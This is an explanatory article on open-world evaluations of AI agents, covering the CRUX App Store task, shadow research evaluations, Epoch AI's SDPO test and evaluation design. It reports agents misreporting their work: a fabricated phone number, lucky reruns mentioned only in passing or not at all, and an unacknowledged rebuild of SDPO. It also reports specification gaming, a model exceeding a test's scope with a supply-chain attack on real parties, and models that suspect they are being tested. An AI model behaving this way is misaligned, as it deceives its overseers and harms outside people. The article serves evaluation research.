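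| Human intervention | None | Allowed for incidental obstacles |
| Method of evaluation | One score, averaged over games | Close reading of the agent's logs |

No single criterion is decisive. For example, Kapoor and colleagues include an experiment in which Claude agents wrote a compiler for the programming language C, even though they worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment.

The main aim is to find out what an agent can do under favourable conditions, since abilities that are rare and expensive today may soon be common. People may therefore help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

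### An agent publishes an app

Kapoor and colleagues started CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project to run such evaluations regularly. The group consists of 17 researchers from academia, government, civil society and industry. In an essay version of their paper, they said they planned a new task every one or two months.

In the first task, the researchers were more interested in how the agent handled the App Store's bureaucracy than in its code. It had to obtain signing certificates, publish a privacy policy, fill in compliance forms and deal with Apple's reviewers. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness that the researchers left almost at its default settings. They gave it a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail, which took about eight hours and $50 to set up. They also did two dry runs, which they stopped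 before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers.

In the main run, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published the privacy policy and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later.

The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 went to building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest went to checking whether Apple had replied, because the researchers had set the agent to wake every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. Partway through the wait, the agent began delegating the checks to smaller agents and keeping shorter notes, though nobody had told it to save money. Its running cost fell from $35 to $3 an hour. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost about $8,400.

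People intervened five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these to Apple's rules or to infrastructure. For instance, Apple blocks simulated clicks on two-factor login requests, and OpenClaw crashed once. The fifth resulted from the agent's own failure to find login details that the researchers had given it earlier. After a hint, it found another stored key and continued.

Kapoor and colleagues found another error in the logs. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for the real one. Apple approved the finished app even though it has a sound switch that does nothing and its App Store screenshots contain formatting errors.

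This was a fairly weak test of how an agent performs in an unknown environment. Apple documents its submission process and app developers have discussed it online for years, so Opus 4.6 had probably learned a good deal about it in training. The dry runs also let the researchers fix problems in the agent's setup before the real attempt. Nobody could have prepared the agent for a particular reviewer's complaints, but the reviewers raised no substantive objections. The result is good evidence that an agent could complete a bureaucratic job with little help in a system its developers did not control, but much weaker evidence that the agent could learn an unfamiliar procedure.

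In Project Vend, another experiment in Kapoor and colleagues' survey, more surprises came from people. Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a Claude-based agent run a small shop with real customers. A later version made a profit each week, but staff at the *Wall Street Journal* talked it into giving everything away.

### Research questions with unpublished answers

A later CRUX evaluation, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), used questions whose answers were not yet public. The researchers took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave an agent the central question of each, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Each paper's authors then graded what the agent wrote. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

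The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both of their papers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the results, reports that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly rejected them based on poor or synthetic data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day. When automated reviews found faults in their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. They left more than half of their model-use budget unspent, although the researchers had encouraged them to use it.

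The developers could not have trained their models on the answers, because only the papers' authors and their close colleagues had them. But these developers know AI research better than any other field, so the type of problem was familiar to them and only the particular questions were new.

An organisation's internal work can also provide tasks that developers have not seen. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

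### Reinventing a training method

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test based on a published paper that was too recent for some models to have learned from. The task, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), was to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. The paper used for the test presents Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen that paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method, the baseline.

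Epoch AI measured how much of SDPO's improvement each model achieved:

share = (model's result − baseline) / (SDPO's result − baseline)

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO 60, for example, a technique that scored 51.5 would have a share of 15%.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%. But its technique made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared results after similar training times and excluded illegitimate gains, the figure fell to 15%. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. According to Owen's longer report of the same title (2026), Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is no real improvement.

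Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckier ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because SDPO is a published success, while failed attempts to beat the same baseline may never have been published. A typical human team with the same resources might also have fallen well short of 100%. ARC-AGI-3's human baseline has a similar bias.

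### How an unknown task expires

Before Epoch AI had finished its write-up, companies released two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not acknowledge this, but it had searched the starting code for the method's name. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither model matched the paper's results, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. These models therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

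Astra's higher score is therefore not evidence that it is more inventive than Sol, because the task had stopped measuring invention. Unlike in Xu and Ren's trap, no developer had to study the task for this to happen. The answer was on the internet when a company collected its next set of training data.

A published result can stay out of new models' training data for only a short time. Suppose companies release each model six months after its training data end. A paper published at the end of January is then missing from the training data of models released before the end of July. If evaluators need four months to turn the paper into a task, they have two months left to test the newest models on it.

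Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat its test. Using a new paper each time would keep the answers unknown, but some papers may be harder to match than others, so a higher score in a later round might reflect an easier paper. Evaluators could correct for this by running both old and new models on a paper newer than either, which would roughly double the computing cost. In shadow evaluations, the answers stay unknown until the original paper appears, but these evaluations require researchers who will share unpublished work and spend time grading an agent's version of it.

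### Repeating a run

Unlike a public benchmark, the App Store run is impossible to repeat exactly, because Apple's forms, reviewers and queue all change, as does the internet the agent can consult. Kapoor and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for realism. They recommend publishing the agent's complete logs so that other researchers can at least check the analysis.

The logs of a long task can contain hundreds of millions of tokens, far too many for people to read in full, and an automated search may miss important errors. Publishing the logs also shortens the time that the task remains useful as a test. Kapoor and colleagues expect future agents to come across descriptions of CRUX evaluations while doing other work, and those agents would learn much more from a complete log than from a description.

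An agent with internet access may also find a solution to its task online. Its success is then weak evidence of how it would do on a new task. A sandbox prevents this, as in Epoch AI's test, but makes the task less realistic, since a person doing the same job would look things up.

A sandbox also cannot remove what a model already learned from the internet. In August 2026 Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. In earlier experiments, the agents had struggled to come up with new ideas, possibly because they concentrated on other people's published attempts. The company therefore cut off internet access this time. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no agent found a fundamentally new method. All the components that worked resembled ones in the literature.

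### What a single run can show

One or two attempts are far too few to establish an agent's success rate. An agent that can publish an app only one time in 20 might succeed when tested once, and an agent that writes an acceptable paper half the time has a 25% chance of having two in a row rejected. One success does show that a task is possible, and two failures show that an agent is not reliable at it.

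Small samples are even worse for ranking agents. Suppose agent A succeeds at a task 70% of the time and agent B 40% of the time, and each tries it once. The possible results are:

- only A succeeds: 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%
- only B succeeds: 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%
- both succeed or both fail: 46%

The test thus identifies the better agent less than half the time. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the evaluators would need about 40 runs of each agent. At $1,000 a run, this would cost $80,000 and send Apple's reviewers 80 test apps.

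Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open-world evaluations should not be used to rank models. They recommend that evaluators who can afford several attempts report the success rate per dollar or the chance of at least one success in a given number of attempts. Readers need to know the number of attempts because an agent with a 10% success rate has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

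They also want evaluators to report costs, which in their survey range from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars with no clear relation to difficulty. The C compiler, for instance, cost about $20,000. Finding out whether a larger budget would have helped requires further runs, which a cheaper setup can make affordable. Waking the app agent less often would have saved most of the $1,000 it cost.

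### Who judges the work

Apple either publishes an app or does not, which gave the App Store task a clear pass-or-fail result, but approval was a coarse measure, as the broken sound switch shows. The C compiler passed 99% of a demanding set of tests, but users complained that it could not compile "hello world", the traditional first program for beginners, without extra work. It was impressive evidence that agents can work productively for weeks, but a much less impressive product. Kapoor and colleagues advise evaluators to specify in advance what ability they are measuring.

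Even when a measure is exact, people may need to check the results. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes how Fable reduced the time needed to train an image-recognition program from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds, beating the human record. Fable also saved time by exploiting the rules, partly on purpose, and the researchers had to regrade a lot to separate these savings from the real improvement.

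Open-ended research can't be scored by a simple measure such as completion time, so shadow evaluations rely on experts who have spent months on the question. These experts know that an AI wrote the paper, and they may prefer their own approach to the agent's. Blind peer review would hide the paper's origin, but Kirgis and colleagues consider it too overstretched and unreliable. They spent more than 100 hours analysing the logs of just two runs.

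The people who run an evaluation may also have expectations. The leaders of the shadow evaluations acknowledge that they are known for their position on whether AI will soon improve itself. They recruited colleagues with other views, published the disagreements, and want to include "adversarial collaborators" in future. This makes the conclusions more credible, but it also means a larger group has to agree on how to run and interpret each test.

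### People outside the test

A real-world test can affect people who never agreed to take part. CRUX added one minor app to Apple's queue. Its researchers told Apple about the experiment four weeks before publishing because spammers might use the same method to submit thousands of apps. In AI Village, a long-running project that gives agents open-ended goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

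A more serious case occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left the model with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. It attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches victims through software or services they rely on.

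Kapoor and colleagues recommend having a second agent watch the first in real time. After the incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, introduced real-time monitoring, restricted internet access and reconsidered the design of its evaluations (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The restrictions make the tests less realistic, because UK AISI had allowed internet access to give agents the tools a real attacker would have.

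### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This figure needs to be compared with how often the model suspects a test in normal use, because a model that was equally suspicious there would also score highly without being able to recognise tests.

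The CRUX researchers told their agent that they were evaluating it. They thought that capable models would increasingly guess this anyway, and that an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so, whatever it believes about the situation. This second reason applies only to successes, since an agent that fails may have lacked the ability or may have held back because it knew about the test. Telling the agent also let the researchers explain which kinds of help it could request freely. But they had said they would count unnecessary requests against it, which may be why it invented a phone number instead of asking for one.

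Suspecting a test can also give an agent useful information. Test problems usually have a solution, so an agent that suspects a test may keep looking for one when it would otherwise give up. In the real world, the same suspicion can be dangerous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the UK AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated parts of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

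Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. However, evaluators who do this will sometimes count an action against a model that correctly recognised a simulation and would have behaved differently outside it.
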